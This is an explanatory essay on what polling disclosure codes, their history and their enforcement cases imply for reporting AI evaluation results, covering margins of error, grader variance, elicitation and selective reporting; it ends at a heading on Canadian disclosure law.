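# What Polling Disclosure Codes Imply for Reporting AI Evaluation Results

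## What do a poll result and an AI evaluation score have in common?

An opinion poll estimates what a large population thinks by asking a small part of it the same questions. An AI evaluation estimates what an AI model can do, or how it tends to behave, by giving it a set of tasks and grading the results. The public usually sees either result as a single figure, the headline score, such as the percentage of adults who approve of the president or the percentage of exam questions a model answers correctly.

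Pollsters have worked for decades under disclosure codes, professional or legal rules that list what a firm must publish about how it obtained a result. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main professional body for pollsters in the United States, last amended its *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* in June 2026. AI evaluation has no rules as settled as these. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on a draft guide to benchmark testing. According to its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". Developers mostly publish their scores in model reports (also called system cards or model cards), which accompany new models. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk,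 McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) found little consistency in the details these reports give. Whether developers could borrow the pollsters' rules depends first on whether poll results and evaluation scores are produced in similar ways.

### From a population to a percentage

In late July 2026, 72% of American adults thought the country was heading in the wrong direction and 26% in the right one, according to AP-NORC (2026), a polling partnership between the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago. Readers can trace the 72% back to its origin using the accompanying methods statement, *Survey Methodology* (AP-NORC, 2026).

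The target population, the people whose views the poll estimates, was adults in the fifty states and the District of Columbia. Nobody has a complete list of them, so pollsters draw people from a list or other source called a sampling frame. NORC's frame covers about 97% of the US household population. It excludes, for example, people whose only address is a P.O. box and some newly built homes.

NORC picked households at random from this frame and invited them by mail, email, telephone and in person to join a standing panel. It then randomly selected panel members for the July poll. The recruitment rate for the panel was 24.9%, and 29.7% of the members invited to this survey completed it. Multiplying the two rates gives a response rate of 7.4%, so roughly seven in every hundred people NORC set out to reach answered the poll. In total, 1,165 people answered, nearly all online.

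Half of them saw the answer options in reverse order, a precaution against people favouring whichever option comes first. Question wording can matter far more. Keeter's *Polling course overview*, an introduction from the Pew Research Center, gives a 1994 example in which 55% agreed that military strength was the best way to ensure peace, but only 36% chose that view in another poll, conducted at the same time, that offered diplomacy as the alternative.

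After the interviews were finished, NORC discarded 83 of them because the respondents had skipped at least half the questions, rushed, or given the same answer to every item in every grid. It then weighted the rest, counting some people's answers more than others' so that the sample matched the country on age, gender, region, race and ethnicity, education and 2024 presidential vote. A firm that didn't weight by past vote could get a different percentage from the same interviews.

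### From an ability to a score

Nobody can directly observe how good a model is at graduate-level science, just as no pollster can directly observe the mood of 260 million adults. The thing an evaluator wants to measure is called the measurement construct. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to decide why they are testing, and then to define the construct precisely, before they run anything. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union. For a safety question, the construct might be a risk, such as a model's usefulness to someone planning a cyberattack.

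The evaluator next chooses the items, which are the individual questions or tasks. To test science, an evaluator might use an existing set such as GPQA-Diamond, which has questions in physics, chemistry and biology. That choice determines how hard the test is and how much each science counts toward the total. An existing set may also have been in the model's training data, in which case part of the score reflects memorization.

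Elicitation is the stage with the loosest equivalent in polling. It covers everything an evaluator does to get a model's best or typical performance, including the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts and the amount of computing allowed. For long tasks, the evaluator also supplies a scaffold, which is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps. The company that runs the model matters too, because two providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities. Evaluators find good settings by trial and error, and the International Network advises them to do this on separate items from those used for the published score. Otherwise they risk fitting the settings to the quirks of the scored items.

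A grader then decides whether each answer counts as correct (or, in a safety test, as harmful). For multiple-choice items, the grader can be a few lines of code. For open-ended answers, it is a person with a marking scheme or, increasingly, another AI model. If it is a model, someone should compare a sample of its judgments with human ones.

The headline score also depends on how the marks are combined. Suppose a model has an independent 30% chance of solving any item on any attempt, and it tries each item five times. Averaged over all attempts, it scores 30%. If an item counts as solved when at least one of the five attempts succeeds, known as pass@5, it scores about 83%. If at least three must succeed, it scores about 16%. All three are honest summaries of the same runs. The average describes typical performance, pass@5 suits a user who can try repeatedly and recognise a right answer, and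 the three-of-five score gives some indication of reliability. A reader who sees only "83%" can't tell which method was used.

A poll result and an evaluation score both depend on a long series of decisions, many of which a competent person could have made differently. But in a poll many people answer one question, while in an evaluation one model answers many questions. The evaluation's items are therefore both the questions, whose wording can affect the answers, and the cases a statistician counts, as respondents are in a poll.

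### What the margin of error covers

If exactly half of all adults hold some view and a pollster questions 1,000 of them at random, the sample will rarely split 500 to 500. Chance makes some samples run high and others low. This is sampling error, and the usual formula for its likely size is

$$\text{margin of error} = 1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where *p* is the share of people who give the answer and *n* is the number of people. The multiplier 1.96 makes the range wide enough to contain the true figure in about 95 samples out of 100.

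For a poll of 1,000 people with a result of 50%, the square root of 0.25/1,000 is 0.0158, and 1.96 times that is 0.031, or ±3.1 percentage points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a paper from the AI developer Anthropic, applies the same formula to right-or-wrong evaluation scores, with items in place of people. For a model that gets half of 200 items right, the square root of 0.25/200 is 0.0354, which gives ±6.9 points. AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023) gives the same ±6.9 for a subgroup of 200 people inside a larger poll. HumanEval, a well-known programming test, has only 164 items, so 200 is not an unfairly small example.

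The margin is widest at 50% and narrows towards either end, so a score of 90% on 200 items carries about ±4.2 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. Small item sets are a particular problem because some items may be needed for tuning. The International Network suggests, as a starting point, keeping only 20–30% of items for the final score and using most of the others for tuning. On a 200-item test, that leaves 40 to 60 items for the final score. The margin at 50% would be ±15.5 points with 40 items and ±12.7 points with 60.

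If a reader has only the headline scores, the difference between two models has a wider margin of error than either score. Two scores of about 50%, each with a margin of ±6.9 points, give a margin of ±9.8 points on the difference. But if both models answered the same items and tended to get the same ones wrong, an analyst can narrow that margin by comparing their results item by item. With a correlation of 0.5 between the results, it falls to ±6.9 points. Miller recommends item-by-item comparison wherever practicable. An outsider can calculate the narrower margin only if the developers publish their item-level results, or at least the correlation.

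All of these calculations assume a simple random sample, in which every case has the same chance of selection, everyone selected responds, and no case carries information about another. Real polls don't meet these assumptions. The formula gives ±2.9 points for the 1,165 people in the July poll, but AP-NORC reports ±3.7 because its figure includes the design effect, the loss of precision that comes from weighting and from how the sample was built. The 1,165 interviews carry about as much information as 700 from a simple random sample. The corresponding loss in AI evaluation can be much larger. DROP, a reading test, asks 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage will tend to get several questions about it wrong. When Miller accounted for this in real results from Anthropic models, the standard error (the quantity that the formula multiplies by 1.96) was three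 times as large, which means the 9,622 questions carried about as much information as a thousand independent ones.

AAPOR holds that the margin of sampling error does not apply to polls that recruit volunteers online, because nobody knows each person's chance of ending up in the sample. Evaluators face a similar problem, which Miller handles by assuming that the items were drawn at random from an infinite, unseen pool of similar questions. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on these particular questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of questions like them. Generalized accuracy carries more uncertainty because it also depends on which items were chosen. One model can therefore be clearly better than another on the fixed set while the evidence about the wider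 universe remains inconclusive. Readers can hardly interpret an error bar without knowing which accuracy it describes.

Even when its assumptions hold, the margin-of-error formula ignores errors from people missing from the sampling frame, people who refuse to answer, loaded questions, and bad weights. Election polls offer a rare chance to measure total error, because they can be checked against the vote. Morris's *Polling Uncertainty, Explained* compared 10,443 US general-election polls from 1998 to 2025 with the certified results. About 23% missed by more than their theoretical margin, compared with the 5% expected from sampling error alone. Some of that excess is specific to elections, since pollsters must also guess who will vote, and some voters decide late. Still, Morris's advice to double the stated margin seems a sensible rule of thumb.

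On the AI side, Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, borrows directly from survey research. Survey methodologists use the term "total survey error" for an accounting that treats every stage of a survey as a source of error, and Messing proposes a "total evaluation error" to match. In one demonstration, three AI graders judged 141 items from a safety benchmark called AILuminate. Differences between the graders accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the estimated score, and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. Adding items does nothing about the graders' share. It only narrows the published margin around a number that may be off for another reason, so a bigger test can produce more misplaced confidence. (Graders are not always the main problem. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with an answer key, most of the variance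 came from the choice of items.)

### Errors that persist and results that stay in the drawer

Some of these errors recur whenever the same organisation measures something. A house effect is a consistent difference, caused by methods, between one organisation's results and those of others measuring the same thing. A polling firm that always asked the 1994 question in its bare form would consistently find more support for military strength than a rival that always named diplomacy as the alternative. Likewise, a laboratory that always scores by pass@5 will report higher numbers than one that allows a single attempt, for the same model on the same items.

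Selective reporting, a separate problem, means publishing some results, versions or analyses and withholding others because of what they show. It can occur even when the methods are flawless. If a campaign in a tied race commissions five polls of 1,000 people each and releases only the most favorable, chance alone will put that poll about 1.8 points above the candidate's true support on average, though every word of it can be accurate. The margin of error doesn't account for this, because it describes one random sample and not a choice among five. An AI developer does the same thing when it tests several variants of a model on a benchmark and publishes only the top score, a practice that McCaslin and colleagues list among known problems in general capability testing.

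A headline score can also mislead by averaging over groups that differ. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of adults held that view, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. The figures for each party are disaggregated results, meaning results broken down by subgroup, task type, test condition or run. They are complete only with the number of cases behind each, because precision drops quickly as groups shrink. In the July poll, the margin was ±5.4 points for the 530 Democrats and ±8.2 for the 256 independents. In AI testing, the breakdown might be by subject. When NIST analysed the answers of 22 models to GPQA-Diamond, the chemistry questions were particularly difficult. A single science score would not show this to someone hoping to use a model for chemistry.

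### Two distinctions

A capability evaluation measures how well a model performs certain tasks. "Safety evaluation" is a looser label that covers propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way; safeguard tests, in which testers try to get around a model's protections; and dangerous capability evaluations, such as tests of knowledge useful for making biological weapons. Dangerous capability evaluations use the same methods as other capability evaluations, but the developer's incentive is reversed. A developer wants a high score on a programming benchmark and so has every reason to elicit the model's best performance, whereas a low score is more convenient on a weapons test, and a careless prompt or too few attempts will help produce one. McCaslin and colleagues describe a related case, in which developers report results only for models with safeguards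 already applied. Such a model may look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed the safeguards. Omitting details about elicitation can therefore hide an inflated score on a programming benchmark or a deflated one on a weapons test.

Whether methods are disclosed is also a separate question from whether they are good. AAPOR's code asks members to take due care in designing their research, but it leaves recommendations on best practice to other documents and forbids members to cite their adherence to the code as evidence of professional competence. McCaslin and colleagues make the same distinction for AI. Their standard addresses how well a developer reports an evaluation, not how good the evaluation was.

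Keeter recounts an experiment in which Pew asked an online sample of volunteers whether they held a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, and 12% of the adults under 30 said yes. Publishing the sample's source, the exact question, the dates and the weights would not make that figure accurate, but readers would learn that the respondents were volunteers recruited online, which is a reason to distrust it.

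## What do polling disclosure codes require, and how did they come about?

American pollsters wrote disclosure rules largely because they could not agree on quality standards. They began arguing about standards in 1946, before AAPOR existed, and the outcome still shapes what a firm has to publish with a poll.

### Two failed predictions and a quarrel over standards

Polling built its early reputation on presidential elections, and two of them damaged it. In 1936 the magazine *Literary Digest* used more than two million mailed-in ballots to predict that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt, but Roosevelt won in a landslide. George Gallup and other pollsters correctly predicted Roosevelt's win from far smaller samples. The *Digest* was wrong because of who received the ballots and who sent them back, which nobody can judge from the headline figure alone.

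In 1948 Gallup and his rivals wrongly predicted that Thomas Dewey would beat Harry Truman. Bower (1949), in *Proceedings of the American Association for Public Opinion Research*, called the year "a crucial one" in the field's brief history, but thought it was far too early to estimate the effects.

The push for a polling code began before the 1948 election, in which polls wrongly predicted that Dewey would win. *Developing Nonresponse Standards* (Smith, 1999) traces the dispute over standards to a conference in Central City, Colorado, where pollsters appointed a committee on standards in 1946. A year later, the draft constitution for AAPOR included a Standards Board. Commercial pollsters feared that such a board would impose onerous requirements on them, and Claude Robinson of the Opinion Research Corporation called the proposal "authoritarian". A later account called the issue "the rock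 on which the AAPOR craft almost foundered".

The quarrel was partly about sampling methods. Academics and government statisticians mostly favoured probability sampling, in which everyone has a known chance of selection. Commercial firms preferred quota sampling, in which interviewers choose whom to approach until they have enough people of each age, sex and so on. A board with authority over methods might have ruled against quota sampling, which most firms relied on for their income. Opponents failed to vote down the standards provisions, but the board became a committee, which sounded milder.

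In September 1948, two months before the election, AAPOR agreed to "commend" but not adopt two documents by leaders of the commercial firms. One listed about 15 facts that every survey report should include. The list did not become binding even after pollsters embarrassed themselves by getting the election wrong. In 1950 the chair of the standards committee declined to press for rules on what makes research good or bad, because earlier committees had struggled to agree on any.

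### From a code of ethics to a list of disclosures

AAPOR adopted its first code in 1960. Some sources give the date as 1970, but the association's own journal, *Public Opinion Quarterly*, published the text in 1960. The code contained ethical principles but no performance standards. Its disclosure rule required members to describe their methods "accurately and in appropriate detail", but didn't specify which details to include.

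The list took another 26 years to become compulsory. In 1967 AAPOR's governing body, the Executive Council, endorsed a set of disclosure standards, but only as desirable practice. Members wrote "Standards for Minimal Disclosure" into the code in 1986. By then AAPOR had incorporated, largely to protect individual members from lawsuits over standards cases, and had set up a procedure for hearing complaints.

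Polling firms had meanwhile formed their own body, the National Committee on Published Polls, in 1968. It became the National Council on Public Polls (NCPP) a year later. (Smith (2020), in *A Meeting Place and More…*, a history of AAPOR by several contributors, dates the founding to 1969 in one place and 1974 in another; the 1999 account explains the change of name and is probably right.) Under the NCPP's own disclosure principles in the late 1990s, firms did not have to volunteer how many people had refused to take part, but the council could demand the figure once somebody questioned a poll. The NCPP was no longer operating by 2020.

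British firms copied the model when they set up the British Polling Council (BPC) in 2004. The council's *About The BPC* acknowledges the NCPP's help. Its *Overview Of The Rules Of Disclosure* requires a firm to try to ensure that news stories include the client's name, the interview dates and method, the population, the sample's size and geographic coverage, and the percentages behind any conclusion. Where practical, stories should also include the full question wording.

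The firm must also make its full computer tables available within two working days, so anyone can look them up without asking. John Curtice, then president of the British Polling Council, explained in a 2015 post for the London School of Economics that these tables show how answers vary with people's demographic and political characteristics. The council's *AGM Minutes* mention a further requirement to disclose all relevant questions, which members adopted to stop clients from cherry-picking.

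The British rules expanded after pollsters misjudged the 2015 general election. An inquiry led by Patrick Sturgis made twelve recommendations. According to the University of Southampton's *General Election Opinion Poll Inquiry publishes report* (2016), these included registering voting-intention polls before fieldwork and publishing significance tests for changes in vote shares. A register would have let outsiders notice polls that were never published. The British Polling Council later reported that it had "responded to" every recommendation, which does not necessarily mean it adopted them all. One response was to require a statement of uncertainty, meant to discourage journalists from treating small movements, or differences between pollsters, as real changes in a party's popularity.

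Like AAPOR, the British Polling Council does not judge the quality of polls. Its *Making A Complaint* states that the council cannot take up complaints about question wording or sampling, and that members may not present their membership as a mark of quality.

### The 2010 revision and the Transparency Initiative

By 2010 many American pollsters were interviewing people through online panels, which the 1986 list did not suit, so AAPOR's members approved a longer one. Research Live's *Poll transparency top priority in AAPOR code revision* lists the additions: who paid for the survey, what incentives respondents received, how much of the population the sampling frame covered, who supplied the frame, how the firm recruited any online panel, and details of weights and design effects.

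The 2010 revision also divided the list into tiers, with some details due at release and others within 30 days of a request. It made clear that AAPOR would apply the code to nonmembers too. According to Smith's history, members of the Executive Council disagreed considerably over both changes, and over whether to stop pollsters from reporting sampling error for volunteer samples.

The same rise of online polling had revived the argument of 1947. Some members wanted AAPOR to declare volunteer samples unscientific, while others pointed out that colleagues made their living from them. AAPOR's president, Peter Miller, proposed to improve the field by publicly recognising organisations that routinely disclosed their methods, without judging the methods themselves. Scott Keeter's chapter in the history describes this as a way to avoid the role of "poll police". Kennedy (2009), in *Transparency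 Initiative*, dates the first announcement to November 2009, and Miller set out the plan in his presidential address the following May.

The initiative also closed a gap in coverage. Only individuals can belong to AAPOR, so their employers had made no commitment to disclose. Henning explained in *On trust, truth and transparency* that the new scheme would make disclosure the organisation's responsibility.

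In the first pilot, participants had to deposit the methodological details of every survey they conducted in a central archive, and most struggled to do so. AAPOR dropped the archive and let organisations publish the details however they liked, as long as they released them with the results. Ten organisations tested this lighter version in 2013, and the scheme opened to the public on 8 October 2014. It uses the code's disclosure standards. According to Johnson in *AAPOR’s Polling Transparency Initiative Officially Launches*, AAPOR's three journals had begun to require the same details from anyone submitting a paper by the launch.

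AAPOR's *Transparency Initiative* describes how membership works now. An applicant submits two sample reports and certifies that the relevant staff have learned the rules. Two reviewers check the reports and may send them back for changes. Every two years, a committee reviews the member's recent reports. AAPOR made membership free so that small organisations would join. Applicants choose their own samples, so the entry check shows that an organisation can disclose properly, but not that it always does.

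Members revised the code again in 2015, and AAPOR issued another version in April 2021 (AAPOR, 2021). The latest revision began with a draft in March 2026. The Executive Council approved the final text unanimously, and members had until 26 May to vote, according to AAPOR's *Your Vote Matters* (2026). Reviews will no longer follow a fixed five-year cycle. In its summary of the changes, AAPOR (2026) promised more frequent reviews to keep up with the use of AI in survey research.

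### What a pollster must publish with the result

Under the June 2026 code, pollsters must disclose twelve items when they release results, whether to the public or to a client. They should also make a reasonable effort to present the items so that readers don't have to search through several sources or links.

| Item | What the pollster must disclose | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Data collection strategy | Whether the work was a survey, focus group, content analysis or something else | Whether it can support a percentage at all |
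| 2. Sponsor and researcher | Who sponsored it, who conducted it, and the original funder if different | Whether somebody with a stake in the answer paid |
| 3. Measurement tools | Exact wording and presentation of the questions behind reported results, plus earlier material likely to affect the answers | Whether wording or order favoured one answer |
| 4. Population | The rules that define it, such as age, place and period | Whether the headline describes the same people as the poll |
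| 5. Sample and recruitment | Probability or volunteer sample, sampling frame, supplier, quotas and incentives | Who could not have taken part, and who chose to |
| 6. Mode | Telephone, web, mail, chatbot and so on, with the languages offered | Whether people answered to an interviewer, and whom language shut out |
| 7. Dates | When data collection took place | Which events could have influenced the answers |
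| 8. Interviews and precision | Human responses from each frame, and sampling error where it applies | Whether the margin of error fits the number of people |
| 9. Weighting | Each step, the variables and the source of the targets | Whether the firm corrected the imbalances that matter |
| 10. Processing and data quality | Checks, exclusions, filled-in answers and coding | Whether discarded or altered answers could have moved the result |
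| 11. Limitations | A general acknowledgement of unmeasured error | Very little about the particular poll |
| 12. Use of AI | The tasks AI performed and how people checked them | Which steps a machine carried out, and under what supervision |

Readers can use some of these items to check others. For example, anyone who knows the number of interviews can calculate the margin of error for a simple random sample and compare it with the published one. AP-NORC's margin for July was wider because it correctly included the design effect. A firm that published the narrower margin for a weighted sample would be leaving out the precision lost to weighting, which is why pollsters must discuss whether their margin accounts for it.

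The weighting item would have been useful in 2016. According to an AAPOR inquiry that Smith's history summarises, many state polls in that year's presidential election included too few people with less education and did not weight by education. Most voters without a college degree preferred Donald Trump, so the omission made Hillary Clinton look stronger than she was. Readers could not detect this from the sample size or the margin of error, but they could see from a list of weighting variables that education was missing.

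Item 10 is the closest the code comes to rules on graders. Pollsters often sort free-text answers into categories, a step they call coding. If software or an AI model does this, the pollster must name it and give the parameters or decision rules. If people do the coding, item 8 calls for the number of coders and any estimates of how well they agreed. The code doesn't require an agreement figure when a machine does the coding. Item 12 covers only how, and at what step, researchers validated the machine's output.

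The limitations item is much weaker because it requires only a general statement, so a firm can comply by pasting the same paragraph under every poll.

Volunteer samples fall under a separate precision rule. Before 2015, AAPOR did not allow any statement of sampling variance for them. Under the current rule, a firm may publish a measure of precision if it defines the measure and describes in detail how it specified the underlying model, validated the model's assumptions and calculated the measure. Such a model might assume that volunteers of a given age, education and past vote answer like everyone else in that group. The margin is plausible only if that assumption is, so readers need to know it. A firm that does not give this explanation must state that it used a non-probability method and offers no measure of precision, and must say how this may affect conclusions about the population.

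Pollsters must also disclose certain steps that they did not take. A firm must say if it did not weight its data, made no quality checks or paid no incentives. If a supplier withheld details of the sample, the pollster must report the gap. AAPOR's *Call for Comments* (2026) explained that readers should not have to infer missing information. Without such a rule, a reader could not tell whether a firm that didn't mention weighting had skipped it or had done it without reporting it.

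The new rules on AI-generated responses follow the same principle. Some firms now have language models answer questions in place of people. These "silicon responses" do not count as participants, and a firm may not call such data a poll or a survey. A pollster who mixes them with real interviews must make clear that some responses did not come from people, state how many people took part, and describe how the other responses were generated.

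The list covers only the results that a pollster chooses to release. None of its twelve items covers how many other polls the client commissioned, or which questions had answers that were never published. Elsewhere the code requires researchers to give a "balanced and accurate portrayal" of their results, but an outsider can hardly check the balance without knowing what is missing. The British rule on relevant questions goes further in this respect.

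### What a reader can get by asking

Seven more kinds of detail are due within 30 days of a request. They cover:

- how the firm recruited and maintained any panel, and how many members dropped out;
- how it trained and supervised interviewers and coders;
- how it screened people out;
- any images or other stimuli it showed;
- what happened to each person in the sample;
- the unweighted number of people behind reported subgroup results;
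- specifications that would let somebody else rebuild any index or statistical model in the report.

Dispositions, the records of what happened to each person in the sample, let a reader calculate the response rate. AP-NORC publishes its 7.4% response rate with the poll, but another firm may wait until somebody asks, and then has 30 days to release its dispositions. This rule eventually resulted from a 2004 campaign by AAPOR's president for pollsters to disclose response rates.

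Pollsters also had to agree on how to calculate a response rate. Smith's 1999 paper reports that around 1980, two researchers sent research firms the final outcome figures for one imaginary survey and asked for its response rate. Forty firms calculated it and gave 29 different answers, from 12% to 90%. With so much variation, a published rate meant little. AAPOR published standard formulas in 1998, and the code now requires anyone who reports a response rate to use them.

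Subgroup sizes matter because weighting can hide a small sample. If a firm interviews 60 people under 30 and weights them to count as 120, it still has no more information than 60 interviews provide. The margin of error for that group at 50% is at least ±12.7 points, even under ideal conditions, but a reader who saw only the weighted number would calculate ±8.9. The American code's rule on this is weak compared with the British tables. It does not require firms to publish any breakdown by subgroup, and they need only provide the unweighted numbers behind the breakdowns they do publish on request.

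The provision on access to data is weaker still. AAPOR's members "share the expectation" that researchers will provide datasets on request, after removing anything that could identify a respondent. Researchers may hold the data back for up to a year to finish their own analysis. If the data still can't be released after that, whoever commissioned the research must explain why. AAPOR adopted this last provision as a compromise in 2015, when its Executive Council doubted that many organisations would be willing or able to release their data. Survey firms often work under contracts that leave the decision to the client, and AAPOR chose not to interfere with those contracts.

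A pollster who discovers an error that could affect how people interpret the results must correct it without being asked. The pollster must try to reach everyone who received the faulty version and, if that version was public, publish the correction in a forum as similar as possible to the original. The same duty applies when a client distorts the findings.

Only during a formal investigation of an alleged breach must the researcher supply enough additional information for a fellow researcher to "conduct a professional evaluation of the study". A reader can complain, but the Executive Council must approve the investigation before this duty applies.

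## Did pollsters follow the codes?

AAPOR's disclosure list had been compulsory, at least on paper, for 28 years when HuffPost (2014) found that most political pollsters were not following it.

The reporters took the two most recent polls, or the only one, from every organisation that had surveyed a state or congressional district in that election cycle. This gave them 140 polls from 86 pollsters. They marked generously, giving pollsters credit for merely mentioning a sampling frame, as long as an ordinary reader could find the mention fairly easily in a news release or on the pollster's website.

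| Detail | Share of the 140 polls | AAPOR's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling frame | 24% | Due at release |
| Sample design (how people were picked from the frame) | 33% | Due at release |
| Weighting or stratifying | 43% | Due at release |
| All three of the above | 16% | Due at release |
| Response rate | 2% (three polls) | Due on request |
| Makeup of the sample | Party 62%, gender 58%, age 55%, race 46%, geography 36% | No rule |
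| Vote choice by subgroup | Party 43%, gender 40%, age 34%, geography 28%, race 24% | No rule |

For 52% of the polls, readers could find nothing about the sampling frame, the design or the weights. Virtually all pollsters have to weight or stratify their samples, so the 57% of polls that didn't mention weighting or stratification almost certainly used it.

Pollsters were often more willing to publish subgroup breakdowns, which AAPOR did not require, than the methodological details it required. This is probably because clients and journalists want to know how women or independents are voting, and few of them ask where the phone numbers came from.

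The audit counted at most two polls per firm, so a tiny firm weighed as much as a national one. It also came a few months before the Transparency Initiative opened, so it can't show whether the initiative worked. By 2020 the initiative had nearly 100 member organisations, according to Smith, but nobody seems to have repeated the audit in the same form. The organisations that volunteered were also probably more open to begin with.

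### What pollsters withheld from their own profession

AAPOR had already found that some pollsters disclosed little even when asked directly. After polls were wrong about the New Hampshire Democratic primary in January 2008, the association set up a committee to find out why and requested details from 21 organisations that had polled there or in three other states. When the committee reported more than a year later, three of the 21 had still not supplied the minimum the code required, according to HuffPost (2009).

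The committee needed more than the minimum disclosure. Weldon (2020) reports in *Standards and scoring to increase transparency for archived public opinion data* that only seven organisations handed over their microdata, the individual answers behind the percentages. Only four gave the gender and race of their interviewers, which mattered in the contest between Hillary Clinton and Barack Obama because people sometimes adjust their answers to suit the interviewer. In a passage of its report quoted by Good Authority, the committee called the missing details "one reason we will never know for certain exactly what caused the problems".

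In September 2009 AAPOR publicly censured one of the 21. Strategic Vision, an Atlanta company, had for more than a year withheld the sponsor of its New Hampshire and Wisconsin polls, the sampling frame, how it identified likely voters, the response rates and the weights. According to AAPOR (2009), it sent two notices after receiving a complaint, and the chief executive, David Johnson, explicitly refused to answer. After learning that AAPOR had provisionally found a violation, he sent some of the information, but never the response rates or weights. The chair of AAPOR's standards committee, Stephen Blumberg, stressed that the investigation had not looked at the accuracy of the polls or the integrity of the company.

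Strategic Vision didn't belong to AAPOR. In Research Live's *Strategic Vision chief vows legal action over AAPOR rap*, the firm's chief, Johnson, likened the censure to a private club criticising his clothes on a public golf course. He said he had given AAPOR everything it wanted, and promised to sue. Research Live (2010) reported that the firm then released no statewide poll for six months. Bad publicity was the only penalty AAPOR could impose on a nonmember, and it may have caused this gap.

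Other firms had left gaps too. A HuffPost article (2009) by a former member of AAPOR's Executive Council found no weighting details in the public archive for Clemson University or Ebony/Jet, and no response rates for those two, the *LA Times* or Rasmussen Reports. As far as the author knew, only one of the 21 had published a response rate with its poll. Blumberg replied that the archive was not up to date and several organisations had explained that they had not produced or kept the information. Only Strategic Vision had flatly refused.

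That is a reasonable line for a voluntary body to draw, but it means AAPOR treats a firm that keeps no records more leniently than one that keeps them and won't share them. It is also hard to tell how consistently AAPOR applies this line, because outsiders can't compare the number of censures with the number of complaints. AAPOR's procedures forbid it to reveal whether anyone has complained about a firm, or what it decided, unless the outcome is a public censure. This secrecy, like AAPOR's incorporation, was partly a defence against lawsuits.

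The other censure of 2009, in February, concerned academic research. Gilbert Burnham of Johns Hopkins University had led a survey, published in *The Lancet* in 2006, which estimated that the US-led invasion had caused about 650,000 Iraqi deaths, far more than most other estimates. An AAPOR member complained, and Burnham, who was not a member, would not cooperate with the eight-month inquiry. According to History News Network's *Public-Opinion Researchers Censure Hopkins Scholar Over Findings on Iraqi Deaths*, he withheld the wording of his questions and the instructions and explanations given to respondents.

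The Los Angeles Times (2009) noted that AAPOR did not reject the estimate itself. Johns Hopkins then barred Burnham from leading research on human subjects for five years, but for a different reason. The university said he had put participants at risk. Daily Research News Online's *Iraqi Death Toll Researcher Barred* (2009) reported that the university stood by his results. The censure therefore did not help the public judge an important and disputed estimate.

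### What outsiders proved about Research 2000

Both of these cases involved a failure to disclose. Research 2000, a small Maryland firm run by Del Ali, had by contrast a reputation for openness. It polled weekly for the political blog Daily Kos, which published detailed results by sex, party and other groups and clearly described how the firm dialled random telephone numbers. When Ali wrote a post explaining his methods in February 2010, political scientists at The Monkey Cage wrote in *Transparency in Polling* (2010) that they were "very pleased".

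That June the site FiveThirtyEight rated Research 2000 among the least accurate election pollsters, and Daily Kos dropped it. Mark Grebner, a political consultant, had noticed something odd in the breakdowns and examined them with Michael Weissman, a retired physicist, and Jonathan Weissman, a wildlife research technician. In *R2K polls* (2010), they described three patterns that real polling could hardly have produced.

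One concerned odd and even numbers. If 43% of men view a politician favourably, that gives no clue as to whether the figure for women will be odd or even, so the two should match about half the time. In Research 2000's favourable ratings they matched in 776 of 778 pairs. The chance of getting at least 776 heads in 778 tosses of a fair coin is less than one in 10<sup>228</sup>. (One way to produce such a pattern is to start from a whole-number result for everybody and place men and women the same distance above and below it. The two figures then always differ by an even number.)

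The results also moved too little from week to week to contain normal sampling error. For the margin between a politician's favourable and unfavourable ratings, the expected variance is

$$\text{variance} = \frac{100(F+U)-(F-U)^2}{N}$$

where *F* and *U* are the two percentages and *N* is the number of people. Research 2000 reported separate results for about 600 independents and about 120 people of "other" affiliation each week. If 60% of a group liked Obama and 30% did not, the variance of his margin would be 13.5 among 600 people and 67.5 among 120. The variance of the gap between the two margins is the sum, 81.

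Grebner and colleagues did this calculation for the ratings reported over 60 weeks and got an average of 80.5, which means the gap should typically have differed from its average by about 9 points. It actually differed by about 3. The gap should also have changed by nearly 13 points from one week to the next, but the typical change was just over one point.

Finally, the overall ratings often rose or fell by one point from week to week but hardly ever stayed the same, although no change should be at least as common as a one-point rise or a one-point fall. People who invent random sequences tend to avoid repetition in the same way.

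Grebner and colleagues concluded that the figures "could not accurately describe random polls", but they did not claim to know how they were produced. The breakdowns could not show whether any interviews had taken place. HuffPost's *Daily Kos & Research 2000* pointed out that this would require the raw data, invoices from call centres, or testimony from interviewers. Such evidence should have been plentiful if the firm had conducted the more than 200,000 interviews it reported.

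Ali called every charge a lie. In the same statement he wrote that he weighted heavily and would adjust the "top line" (the result for the whole sample) at his own discretion within the margin of error, and then adjust the subgroups too. It is unclear which results he meant. HuffPost's writer commented that if they included people's opinions, every pollster he knew would consider the practice deceptive.

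Daily Kos sued, and the parties settled. Ali had paid $9,000 by spring 2011 but then missed a larger instalment, according to Research Live's *Research 2000 pays thousands to settle Daily Kos case*. A default judgment of more than $350,000 followed in July 2012, according to doc.surf's *Research 2000*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. The case never produced a public examination of the firm's records.

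A pollster can write a convincing account of random dialling without having called anyone. Inventing thousands of subgroup figures that vary by the right amount and agree with one another is much harder, which is a strong argument for publishing disaggregated results. Such results don't prove honesty, since a forger with some statistical training could simulate the random variation. Individual-level data would be even harder to fake, and Research 2000 was one of the firms that declined to give AAPOR's committee that data for New Hampshire.

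### Disclosure by law in Canada

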